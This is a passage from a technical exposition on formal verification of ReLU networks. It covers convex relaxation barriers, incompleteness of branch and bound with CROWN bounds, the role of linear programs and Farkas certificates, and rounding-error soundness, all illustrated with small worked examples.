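The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately as a function of its pre-activation, a restriction that researchers have dropped in several ways. In the previous section's example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and g2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The true maximum of g1 + g2 is 2, but the triangle relaxation, which relaxes each neuron separately, gives 3.

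Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still treat one neuron at a time, but as a function of all its inputs. The triangle's upper line for the first neuron is g1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1. At the input (1, −1) this allows g1 = 1, although the neuron outputs 0. Over the box of inputs, the constraints g1 ≤ x1 + 1 and g1 ≤ x2 + 1 also hold, and the second forces g1 to 0 at that point. The other neuron satisfies g2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding this to g1 ≤ x2 + 1 gives g1 + g2 ≤ 2, which is exact. However, a neuron with many inputs can require exponentially many such constraints, so a solver has to add them gradually, picking those that its current solution violates. In Example A each neuron has only one input, so this method produces the same triangle and the same bound of −0.5.

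Multi-neuron relaxations instead enclose the inputs and outputs of several neurons in one convex region. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) introduced the first such relaxation, which the verifier kPoly applies to groups of at most k unstable neurons. The ideal region for a group is the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and outputs the group can produce. Minimising a linear function over a convex hull gives the same result as minimising over the original set, so a hull that covered the whole network would give exact bounds. However, a group of k neurons can have up to 2^k activation patterns, and the computation needed to find its hull grows quickly with k. The verifier PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) therefore computes approximate hulls.

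Semidefinite relaxations describe the ReLU differently. The output g equals ReLU(h) exactly when g ≥ 0, g ≥ h and g(g − h) = 0. *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this description. The method replaces every number with a vector and every product with an inner product, which gives a convex problem called a semidefinite program. The value of a variable is then its inner product with the vector that represents the constant 1. Because the program contains the products of all pairs of neurons, it can capture some of the interactions within a layer. For g1 + g2, the basic version gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is better than 3 but not exact.

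It does not help in Example A. We can represent the constant 1 by the vector (1, 0), x by (0, 1), g1 by (0, 0) and g2 by (0.5, 0.5). The inner products of g2 with itself and with x are both 0.5, as the equation g(g − h) = 0 requires. All the other conditions hold too. But g1 has the value 0 and g2 the value 0.5, so the bound is again −0.5.

| Relaxation | Lower bound in Example A | Upper bound on g1 + g2 |
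|---|---|---|
| Triangle for each neuron | −0.5 | 3 |
| One neuron over all its inputs | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both neurons jointly | 0 | 2 |
| Basic semidefinite | −0.5 | 2.41 |
| True value | 0 | 2 |

A semidefinite program for a network with 1,000 neurons has about a million entries in its table of products, so solving it takes far more computation than a CROWN pass. Salman and colleagues add that it was unclear how to extend the method beyond ReLUs, and that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one for a layer with a single neuron.

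### What a relaxation can express

Two networks can compute the same function but lead to different bounds. In Example B, the function can also be written as

f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

The inner ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the outer one receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5 and outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic alone now gives the exact range of f, from 0.1 to 0.6. Does every function have some network that a given relaxation can bound exactly?

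In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which continuous piecewise linear functions, the class that ReLU networks compute, can be written as a network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs. For functions of one input, interval arithmetic suffices if the function only rises or only falls, as in Example B. DeepPoly's lines and the triangle relaxation suffice for these functions and for all convex ones. A multi-neuron relaxation suffices for every function of one input, using a network with a single hidden layer.

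With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even for max(x1, x2). Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. A finite network bends along only finitely many lines, so near some point on the diagonal x1 = x2, every ReLU either bends along the diagonal or does not bend. After rescaling the region around that point, they replaced the network with x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) without making the triangle bounds looser. On the unit square, the upper line for this ReLU is 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5, so the upper bound on the output reaches 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, while the true maximum is 1. The exact maximum is easy to find without a relaxation because the function never decreases in either input, so its maximum is at the upper corner of the box.

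Mao and colleagues extended the negative results to multi-neuron relaxations. They considered the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer, which takes the convex hull of all neurons in a layer at once, whatever the cost. A network with one input x between −1 and 1, adapted from their proof, shows how it fails. Its first layer outputs g1 = ReLU(x + 1) and g2 = ReLU(x), and the margin is

f = |g1 − 1| + |g2 − 0.5| − 0.4.

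Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). As x increases from −1 to 1, (g1, g2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The smallest value of f on this bent path is 0.1, so f ≥ 0 is true. But the path's convex hull also contains the midpoint of its endpoints, (1, 0.5), where f is −0.4. Constraints on the second layer cannot exclude this point because they do not link that layer's neurons back to x. The best bound is therefore −0.4 or lower, and increasing the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

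A relaxation that covers several layers at once would solve this example, but Mao and colleagues showed that the problem returns in deeper networks. They inserted enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged to keep the relaxation from covering both halves of the original network at once. For any fixed fraction of the depth below 1, they constructed networks on which a relaxation covering that fraction of consecutive layers has an arbitrarily large error. Only the convex hull of the entire network is always exact. Mao and colleagues call this result the universal convex barrier and extend it to other activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid.

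For any relaxation with finite resources, any convex polytope as the input region, and any desired error, the theorem guarantees that there is a network on which the relaxation has at least that error. The network is chosen last, so it can depend on the relaxation. The theorem does not guarantee that trained networks resemble it. Unlike the hardness argument, the theorem does not assume that P ≠ NP.

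Mao and colleagues also identify two ways to recover exact bounds. One changes the network. If the true minimum m and maximum M of the output y are known, extra neurons can compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M).

This leaves every real output unchanged. The two ReLU inputs always differ by M − m, so their outputs differ by between 0 and M − m. A joint relaxation includes this constraint and returns the exact bounds m and M. The construction is only of theoretical interest, because it requires knowing m and M in advance.

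Mao and colleagues contrast this result with the impossibility proof for max(x1, x2), but their construction only has to be exact on one chosen region, while the proof concerns exactness on every box. On the unit square, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2))) computes the maximum, and even interval arithmetic gives its exact range, from 0 to 1. On smaller boxes, such as the one where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too wide.

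The other way is to divide the input region. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any part whose image after every layer is a convex polytope, because taking the hull then adds no impossible points. In the example above, cutting the region at x = 0 splits the path (g1, g2) into two line segments. The region must be cut again wherever a later layer bends its input. Cutting until the state of every unstable neuron is fixed always makes the relaxation exact, but fewer cuts may be enough. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations has to examine 2^(d−1) subproblems (more than a million for d = 21), while the joint relaxation is exact without any split.

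Single-neuron relaxations can therefore also become exact if branch and bound splits every unstable neuron. However, Mao and colleagues assume throughout that a linear program computes the bounds. Unlike CROWN, a linear program takes every split constraint into account.

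## Why splitting every neuron is not enough

CROWN only partly uses the split constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0, so it can fail to prove a true property even after branch and bound has split every unstable neuron.

### Branch and bound on neurons

Splitting an unstable neuron creates two subproblems, one with h ≥ 0 and one with h ≤ 0. Every input belongs to at least one of them, so proving the property in both proves it for the subproblem they came from. The verifier discards each subproblem whose bound is at least 0 and splits the others on another neuron. At any moment, the smallest bound among the subproblems is a lower bound for the whole region.

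The verifier has proved the property once no subproblems remain. To look for a counterexample, it can evaluate the real network at the input where the linear lower bound is smallest. Wang and colleagues also use the network's output at that input as an upper bound on the true minimum.

*Learning to Split*, a 2025 paper, describes the subproblems as a binary tree in which each node's two children fix the same ReLU, one as active and the other as inactive. The choice of neuron does not affect soundness, but it can change the size of the tree considerably. BaBSR, a widely used rule, scores each unstable neuron by quickly estimating how much splitting it would raise the lower bound, then splits the neuron with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, runs bound propagation on the subproblems each would create, and splits the one that improves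 the bound most.

The extra work can reduce the total running time. Wang and colleagues ran both rules with the same bounding method on 100 properties of the image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs. BaBSR averaged about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds per property, while FSB averaged about 208,000 branches and 118 seconds. Other rules are learned. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of verifiers that use linear programs, choosing splits with a graph neural network reduced the average number of branches from 585 to 301 on the easiest problem set.

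A verifier must also decide which subproblem to examine next. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues start with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025). They report speedups of up to 80 times, with the clearest benefit for false properties, where one counterexample ends the search.

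### Why exact bounds seem guaranteed

Splitting every neuron does not make branch and bound complete with every sound bounding method. The search must end, because the number of leaves is finite. The margin in each leaf is also a linear function of x, and CROWN can minimise such a function exactly over a box. However, these two facts are not enough to guarantee completeness.

Xu and colleagues observe that earlier work usually assumed that splitting every neuron makes a verifier complete. The assumption also appears in later papers. For example, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) states that splitting ReLUs "ultimately yields a complete verifier" and cites the β-CROWN paper. The statement is correct for β-CROWN, a variant of CROWN that takes the split constraints into account, but not for every other method.

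Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues prove completeness by arguing that a fully split subproblem is linear, so any counterexample found there must be real. This argument works for their own baseline, which uses linear programs. They also allow other approximate verifiers, provided that a smaller set of possible outputs always gets a smaller enclosure. CROWN can violate this condition after a split, as Example B will show.

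A leaf consists of a linear function and the set of inputs on which that function equals f. The argument fails because CROWN minimises the correct function over the whole input region instead of over that set.

### What CROWN does with a split

For the case h ≥ 0, Xu and colleagues set the neuron's lower bound l to 0, and for the case h ≤ 0 they set its upper bound u to 0. CROWN then treats the neuron as stable and replaces it with the identity in the first case and with zero in the second. It substitutes back to the input and minimises the resulting function a·x + k over the original box, including inputs for which h has the wrong sign.

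CROWN cannot easily add the constraint to this last step. Its closed formula takes the better end of each coordinate's range separately, which works because the coordinates of a box vary independently. A split constraint links them. For example, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cuts a square along its diagonal, so the smallest permitted x1 depends on x2. In deeper layers, h is not a linear function of x until the verifier has fixed the earlier neurons. Examples A and B have only one input, so a programmer could shorten the interval, but this does not work for a general split in a network with many inputs.

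In Example B, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, the best bound before any split is −0.15. Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron, with h2 = x − 0.5, and tunes α for the first:

- h2 ≥ 0: f(x) ≥ αx − (x − 0.5) + 0.1 = (α − 1)x + 0.6, which gives 0.6 with α = 1
- h2 ≤ 0: f(x) ≥ αx + 0.1, which gives 0.1 with α = 0

Both bounds are positive, so a single split proves the property. Now suppose the verifier splits the first neuron, with h1 = x, instead:

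- h1 ≥ 0: f(x) ≥ x − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.1 = 0.75x − 0.15, which gives −0.90 at x = −1
- h1 ≤ 0: f(x) ≥ 0 − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.1 = −0.25x − 0.15, which gives −0.40 at x = 1

Both bounds are worse than the −0.15 from before the split. The first neuron has a positive weight, so CROWN uses its lower line αh. The identity and zero are simply this line with α = 1 and α = 0, two slopes that were already available. The split therefore rules out every slope in between, and CROWN gains nothing in return because it drops the constraint. (The verifier can keep the −0.15, since a bound for the whole region also holds for any part of it, but this does not prove the property either.)

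The second neuron has a negative weight, so CROWN uses its upper line. Between l and u, both the identity and zero lie on or below that line, so replacing the line with either one tightens the bound. In a network with one hidden layer, splitting a neuron with a positive output weight therefore never improves CROWN's best tuned bound, and splitting one with a negative weight never worsens it. This rule does not directly apply to deeper networks, where the sign of a neuron's coefficient can depend on the slopes and splits in later layers.

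### The published counterexample

Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound is incomplete if CROWN-style bound propagation is its only bounding method. Their counterexample is Example A, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with both neurons split.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Function in the leaf | CROWN's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | −x | −1 |
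| on | off | x | −1 |

Xu and colleagues define "off" as h < 0. The last two leaves then each require both x ≥ 0 and x < 0, so they contain no inputs. (If "off" means h ≤ 0, they contain only x = 0, where f is 0.) But CROWN minimises −x and x over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets −1 both times. The overall bound is the smallest of the four, −1, which is worse than the −0.5 that tuning α gives before any split. The property is true, but this bound does not prove it.

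The two pre-activations are equal, so they must have the same sign. A later remark in the paper's appendix wrongly states the opposite, that they cannot both be nonnegative or both be negative, which contradicts the appendix's own list of leaves.

In the counterexample, the verifier has split both neurons, but a verifier that tunes α can prove the property by splitting only the second. For h2 ≥ 0 the bound is (α − 1)x, which is 0 with α = 1, and for h2 ≤ 0 it is αx, which is 0 with α = 0. A branching rule that computed the tuned bounds for both candidates would choose this split. Without tuning, splitting the neurons in either order fails to prove the property. CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 here, so the case h2 ≤ 0 gets the bound x, with a minimum of −1, and this minimum remains after splitting the first neuron as well. Completeness must hold for every network, so the counterexample shows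 that splitting every neuron does not guarantee it.

### Impossible leaves and misjudged leaves

Example A shows only one of the two ways in which a leaf can fail. Example B shows both.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Function in the leaf | CROWN's bound | Inputs in the leaf | True minimum in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.6 |
| off | off | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.1 |
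| off | on | 0.6 − x | −0.4 | none | none |
| on | off | x + 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.1 |

The leaf with the first neuron off and the second on has inconsistent splits, meaning no input satisfies both constraints. A verifier that detected this could discard the leaf, but CROWN gives it a bound of −0.4, so an empty subproblem appears to violate the property.

The splits in the last row are consistent, since every input from 0 to 0.5 satisfies them. CROWN fails because it does not use the constraint x ≥ 0 and evaluates x + 0.1 at x = −1. Discarding the impossible leaf would therefore leave the overall bound at −0.9. In Example A, discarding the impossible leaves would be enough only because the function is constant in the other two leaves.

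This distinction exposes a gap in another proof by Xu and colleagues. They argue that CROWN-style bounds become complete once a linear program has detected every infeasible leaf, because bound propagation gives the exact minimum in each feasible one. The last row of the table is a counterexample if bound propagation minimises over the whole input region, as it does in CROWN. The linear program must therefore minimise f over each feasible leaf as well as check feasibility.

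Impossible leaves can far outnumber possible ones. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at most at one point, so N neurons divide the interval into at most N + 1 pieces. For 20 neurons, at most 21 of the 1,048,576 activation patterns cover more than a single point. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a line, and 20 lines divide a square into at most 211 pieces. This limit is much looser for images with thousands of inputs, but some combinations of neuron states can still be impossible when the neurons' pre-activations are closely related.

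Bound propagation detects some conflicts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a 2026 paper, describes how verifiers use the computed bounds to find impossible assignments and neurons whose state is determined. Suppose a first-layer neuron outputs ReLU(x) and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation ReLU(x) − 0.5. If the verifier sets the first neuron to off and recomputes the bounds, this pre-activation becomes exactly −0.5. The second neuron must then be off, so the verifier never creates the impossible case where the first is off and the second is on.

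In Example A, recomputing the intermediate bounds does not help. Both neurons are in the first layer, and CROWN computes their bounds directly from the input box, so splitting one leaves the other's bounds unchanged. Recomputing also takes a lot of compute. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations keep the intermediate bounds from the start of the search and mainly improve the output bound.

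### Counterexamples from outside the leaf

CROWN's lower bound in a leaf is the minimum of a linear function. The input that gives this minimum may lie outside the leaf, where the function no longer describes the network. In the last row of Example B's table, the linear function x + 0.1 reaches its minimum of −0.9 at x = −1, but the network's real margin there is f(−1) = 0.1. A verifier that reported x = −1 as a counterexample would wrongly declare a true property false. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues therefore check every candidate counterexample on the network and call those that fail the check spurious.

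An input from outside the leaf can still be a real counterexample. If the constant in Example B is −0.1 instead of +0.1, the same leaf still gives x = −1, where the real margin is f(−1) = −0.1. The verifier therefore needs to check only that the input lies in the original region and that f is negative at that input.

CROWN can also fail to find any counterexample to a false property. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) + 2·ReLU(0.3 − x) + 0.5x − 0.2

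for x between −1 and 1. (A stable neuron can carry the term 0.5x.) The margin is −0.05 at x = 0.3, so the property is false. The four leaves have these linear functions:

- both on: −0.5x + 0.1, smallest at x = 1
- first on, second off: 1.5x − 0.5, smallest at x = −1
- first off, second on: −1.5x + 0.4, smallest at x = 1
- both off: 0.5x − 0.2, smallest at x = −1

Every minimum is negative, so CROWN certifies no leaf. The only candidate counterexamples are x = −1 and x = 1, but the real margins there are positive, at 1.9 and 1.0. The verifier has therefore split every neuron without finding a proof or a counterexample. A separate attack algorithm would probably find a counterexample near x = 0.3, but minimizing the leaf bounds does not produce that point.

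### Why more running time does not help

After the last split, the verifier cannot tighten its bounds any further. No unstable neurons remain, so there are no slopes α to tune, and CROWN has already found the exact minimum of each leaf's linear function over the box.

For a network with one hidden layer, a short formula gives the final result. Suppose that all neurons are unstable, that v is a neuron's output weight, and that d is the constant in the output. Some leaves contain the term v·h for this neuron and others contain 0. Because CROWN considers every leaf at every x in the box, the smallest bound over all leaves is the minimum over the box of

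d + the sum over all neurons of min(v·h(x), 0).

The term min(v·h, 0) equals a neuron's true contribution to f, v·ReLU(h), when the weight v is negative, but it is too low by v·|h| when v is positive. In Example A the formula gives −|x|, with a minimum of −1. In Example B it gives min(x, 0) + min(0.5 − x, 0) + 0.1, with a minimum of −0.9 at x = −1. The fully split search therefore computes the exact minimum of a function that lies below f. To do better, the verifier must use the split constraints or divide the input region.

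On large networks, the verifier rarely splits every unstable neuron. Wang and colleagues note that most real runs finish or run out of time before then. Ignoring the split constraints still slows the search, because it loosens the bounds throughout the tree and causes unnecessary splits.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two inputs x and y between −1 and 1 and the split constraint x − y ≥ 0, which bound propagation cannot use when it bounds x + y. The constraint makes no difference to x + y, which ranges from −2 to 2 either way, but it does matter for a neuron with the pre-activation y − 0.5x − 1. There it lowers the maximum from 0.5 to −0.5, so the neuron is always off. CROWN still treats the neuron as unstable, and the verifier may split it unnecessarily.

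## What the linear-programming step does

CROWN fails in a leaf because it minimises the correct linear function over too many inputs. A linear program minimises the same function over only the inputs that satisfy the split constraints, so it finds the exact minimum of the margin in that leaf.

### The linear program at a leaf

Every ReLU in a leaf has a fixed state, so each pre-activation and the margin are linear functions of the input x. Write p·x + q for the pre-activation of a neuron, where each neuron has its own p and q, and a·x + k for the margin. The linear program is to minimise a·x + k subject to

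- x lies in the box around x0, so each coordinate differs from that of x0 by at most ε
- p·x + q ≥ 0 for every neuron that the leaf sets to "on"
- p·x + q ≤ 0 for every neuron that the leaf sets to "off".

Each split adds one linear inequality. A stable neuron adds none, because its intermediate bounds already determine its sign.

In the previous section's two-layer network, the second neuron's pre-activation is ReLU(x) − 0.5. If the first neuron is on, the split "second neuron on" becomes x − 0.5 ≥ 0. If the first neuron is off, the split becomes −0.5 ≥ 0, which no input satisfies.

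Wang and colleagues write the program with separate variables for every pre-activation and output, linked by equations. This version is equivalent in a leaf, and it also covers subproblems that still have unsplit neurons, because each of those neurons gets its triangle relaxation.

Any input that satisfies the constraints of a leaf produces the leaf's activation pattern in the real network, so a·x + k equals f(x) there. The solver can return one of three results:

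- **Infeasible.** No input belongs to the leaf, and the verifier discards it.
- **A minimum of at least 0.** The property holds for every input in the leaf, so the verifier has proved this leaf.
- **A negative minimum.** The solver also returns the input at which the minimum occurs. This input lies in the region and f is negative there, so it is a real counterexample and the search ends.

No other result is possible, because a linear function cannot decrease without limit over a bounded box. There are finitely many leaves, and together they cover the region, so the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

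The third result is reliable only in a leaf. Before the search reaches a leaf, the solution may contain neuron outputs that the triangle relaxation allows but the network cannot produce. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how a verifier checks whether the solution satisfies every ReLU equation. If it does, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits another neuron.

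### The two difficult leaves of Example B

In Example B, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, CROWN gave negative bounds in two leaves. With the first neuron off and the second on, the linear program is to minimise 0.6 − x subject to

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1,  x ≤ 0,  x − 0.5 ≥ 0.

No x is at most 0 and at least 0.5, so the solver reports that the program is infeasible. With the first neuron on and the second off, the program is to minimise x + 0.1 subject to

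−1 ≤ x ≤ 1,  x ≥ 0,  x − 0.5 ≤ 0.

These constraints leave the interval from 0 to 0.5, where the minimum margin is 0.1, at x = 0. The margin is constant in the other two leaves, at 0.6 in one and 0.1 in the other. The smallest value over all leaves is therefore 0.1, which is the true minimum of f and proves the property.

If the constant in Example B is −0.1 instead of +0.1, the second program returns x = 0 with the value −0.1, which equals f(0). The linear program also solves the case in which CROWN split every neuron without finding a proof or a counterexample. The margin in that case was ReLU(x − 0.3) + 2·ReLU(0.3 − x) + 0.5x − 0.2. In the leaf with the first neuron on and the second off, the program minimises 1.5x − 0.5 for x between 0.3 and 1. It returns the counterexample x = 0.3, where the margin is −0.05.

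Xu and colleagues define "off" as h < 0, but linear programs allow only non-strict inequalities, so the constraint becomes h ≤ 0. This adds inputs with h = 0 to the leaf. Both linear pieces of the ReLU equal 0 at h = 0, so the leaf's linear function still equals f at the added inputs. In Example A, the two leaves with conflicting splits then contain only x = 0, so both programs return the correct value, 0. The solver proves these leaves instead of reporting them as infeasible.

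### A gap in Theorem 3.2

Theorem 3.2 of Xu and colleagues requires less of the linear program. It states that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds is complete if linear programming detects every infeasible leaf. The proof considers the worst case, in which the verifier has split all N unstable neurons and so has 2^N leaves. It has four steps:

1. The leaves cover the whole input region. Infeasible leaves are empty, so the feasible ones cover the region on their own.
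2. In a leaf every pre-activation is linear in x, so a linear program can decide whether any input satisfies all the splits. The verifier removes the leaves for which none does.
3. In each remaining leaf the network is a linear function, and bound propagation "can give an exact minimum" of it.
4. The smallest of these minima is the minimum of f over the region, which decides the property.

The third step is wrong for CROWN. The previous section showed this with the leaf of Example B where the first neuron is on and the second is off. A feasibility check keeps this leaf because x = 0.25 satisfies both splits, but CROWN's bound there stays at −0.9 instead of the true 0.1.

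Xu and colleagues define the bound as a minimum over the input region, and they use the full interval in all four leaves of their counterexample, Example A. The step would be correct if bound propagation minimised over the leaf instead.

A verifier that splits the first neuron first reaches this leaf. Splitting the second neuron first and tuning α avoids it, because that proves the property at once. But the theorem is stated for any order of splits, and its proof explicitly covers the case in which the verifier has split everything.

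The repair is small. The linear program has to minimise the margin in every leaf that bound propagation leaves unproved, and the solver detects infeasible leaves in the course of doing so. A verifier can also add the condition f(x) < 0 to the constraints and ask only whether the enlarged system has a solution. If it has none, then either the leaf is empty or the property holds throughout it. With this extra condition, a feasibility check is sufficient after all. (Replacing f(x) < 0 with f(x) ≤ 0 would not be harmless, unlike the change to the splits. In Example A every input satisfies f(x) ≤ 0, although the property f(x) ≥ 0 is true.)

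The algorithm in the same paper already includes the step that the theorem omits. Its pseudocode uses linear programming to compute a bound for each subproblem, and the text distinguishes subproblems proved this way from those found infeasible. The error is therefore in the theorem and its proof, and it does not affect what the linear program computes.

Later work partly corrects the account. In their completeness proof for β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues correctly require the method to find the global minimum of the linear program with split constraints once the verifier has split every unstable neuron. But the same passage still attributes the incompleteness of CROWN alone to undetected infeasible splits, as does Xu and colleagues' conference poster. Neither mentions feasible leaves whose bounds are too low.

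Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, make the same assumption as the theorem. They state that the bounds from their two propagation methods are exact once every ReLU is in one of its linear pieces, and conclude that at most 2^N branches are necessary. Their algorithm does not rely on this claim either. In each branch, it uses a linear program to search for an input that lies in the region, satisfies the splits and violates the property according to the linear bounds. In Example B's feasible leaf, such an input would be an x between 0 and 0.5 with x + 0.1 ≤ 0. None exists, so the branch is finished. When the linear program finds a candidate, the algorithm searches locally from it for a real counterexample, and splits another neuron if that search fails.

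### When the verifier calls the solver

Solving linear programs is slow compared with bound propagation on a GPU, so Xu and colleagues use them only when further splitting no longer improves the bounds or when the verifier has split all unstable neurons.

Their pseudocode calls the solver when the list of unproved subproblems reaches a threshold, without checking either condition. The experiments set this threshold to 12,000 because GPU memory was limited. Xu and colleagues argue that this rule covers the worst case, since the verifier then checks every subproblem deep in the search tree. But on a small network, the list never gets that long. The search tree for a network with 13 unstable neurons has at most 8,192 leaves, and the trees for Examples A and B have four each.

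Suppose a verifier follows the pseudocode literally on Example A and splits the first neuron first. After the second round of splits, two subproblems with the bound −1 remain. The verifier has nothing left to split, and the list is far too short to trigger the linear program, so it makes no further progress. An implementation therefore needs the rule about fully split subproblems as well. That rule alone is enough for completeness, provided the linear program minimises the margin. The other two rules save time and memory.

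Once the list reaches the threshold, the verifier solves the linear programs one after another, or in parallel on several processor cores. The programs use the intermediate bounds that α-CROWN already tuned. Many of these subproblems are not yet leaves, but the linear program can still improve on bound propagation. In Example B with only the first neuron split and set to on, CROWN's bound is −0.90. The linear program adds x ≥ 0 and minimises x − g2 + 0.1, where g2 is the second neuron's output and can be at most 0.25(x + 1). The minimum is −0.15 at x = 0, which is much tighter but still inconclusive.

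If solving the linear program proves a subproblem or shows that it is infeasible, the verifier goes back to the parent, the subproblem before the last split, and solves a linear program for that too. If this proves the parent or shows that it is infeasible, the verifier removes all the parent's descendants from the list. This is sound because every input in a descendant also belongs to the parent. It can save a lot of work, since a parent with k levels of splits below it may have 2^k descendants.

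The benefit depends on the order of the splits. In Example B, suppose the verifier split the second neuron first and has just discarded the leaf with the second neuron on and the first off. That leaf's parent has only the constraint x ≥ 0.5. The triangle relaxation requires g1 ≥ x, so the parent's margin, g1 − (x − 0.5) + 0.1, has a minimum of 0.6. This verifies the parent, so the verifier can delete the leaf with both neurons on without bounding it separately.

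If the verifier splits the first neuron first, the parent of the same infeasible leaf has only the constraint x ≤ 0. The second neuron's triangle still allows an output of 0.25 at x = 0, which gives a minimum of −0.15. The parent therefore stays open, and the verifier has to settle the other leaf separately.

### Certificates of infeasibility

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A solver's report that a leaf is infeasible can be checked with a short proof instead. By Farkas' lemma, a system of inequalities of the form "linear expression ≤ constant" has no solution exactly when some combination of them with nonnegative multipliers gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1.

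The infeasible leaf of Example B has the constraints

x ≤ 0  and  −x ≤ −0.5.

Adding the two constraints gives 0 ≤ −0.5. The certificate consists of the multipliers, which are 1 for each of these constraints and 0 for each side of the box. If the second pre-activation were 2x − 1, its constraint would be −2x ≤ −1 and the multipliers for the two constraints would be 2 and 1. The solver has to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

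The same kind of certificate covers leaves that are feasible and safe. In the leaf with the first neuron on and the second off, a counterexample would have to satisfy −x ≤ 0 and x + 0.1 < 0. Adding these gives 0.1 < 0, which is false, so the leaf contains no counterexample. When the property is true, a verifier can therefore certify every leaf this way.

Isac and colleagues added such certificates to the verifier Marabou, which uses the simplex method. Their version of the lemma combines equations and then applies the bounds on the variables. In Example B, the definitions h1 = x and h2 = x − 0.5 give the equation h1 − h2 − 0.5 = 0. The splits require h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0.

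The full proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's splits, with a vector of multipliers at each leaf. A separate checker confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU and that each vector leads to a contradiction. Some deductions depend on the ReLU itself, for example that an output is 0 if the pre-activation is at most 0. The proof lists these as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows a rule from an agreed set. Checking each leaf is quick, but a proof may have exponentially many leaves. Isac and colleagues point out that short proofs for every true property would imply NP = coNP, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

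The method was tested on 180 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks also used to test Reluplex. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of these properties, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected the certificates of only 77 leaves. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 were infeasible, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. However, the experiments switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the proofs do not cover its preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts.

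Many lemmas play no part in the final contradictions. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues trace which lemmas each leaf uses and delete the rest. Their best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The checker can also contain bugs, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker based on a version of Farkas' lemma with a machine-checked proof.

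Certificates can also speed up the search. The one for Example B uses only the splits "first neuron off" and "second neuron on", so these two can never occur together, whatever the states of the other neurons. In a network with these two and 28 other unstable neurons, this single certificate rules out 2^28 activation patterns, about 268 million. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) attaches each certificate to the splits it depends on and turns it into a rule that at least one of those splits must be false. Achterberg, Berthold and colleagues describe a related technique in *conflict_general.c*, a source file of the integer-programming solver SCIP. From an infeasible linear program, SCIP derives a valid constraint that no point in the current subproblem satisfies, then uses it in the rest of the search.

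### Tolerances and rounding errors

The completeness argument requires the solver to calculate exactly. Most LP solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance, often about one millionth. Suppose a leaf requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.0000001. The leaf is empty, but a solver with this tolerance may accept x = 0. Large weights can magnify the error that such violations cause in the margin. If the margin is 1,000,000·x and the leaf requires x ≥ 0, the true minimum is 0, but the solver may accept x = −0.000001 and return −1.

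Some solver errors make the verifier less complete but not unsound. For example, the verifier may keep an empty leaf or find a supposed counterexample that fails when it evaluates the network. Errors are more serious when the solver discards a leaf that contains an input or reports a minimum that is too high, because the verifier can then certify a false property.

An attacker can provoke such errors deliberately. *No Soundness in the Real World* refers to a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical weaknesses in the MILP solver behind a supposedly complete verifier. According to the paper, sound bound-propagation methods avoid these weaknesses by accounting for rounding in their bounds. Adding a floating-point LP solver to make such a method complete may therefore make it unsound.

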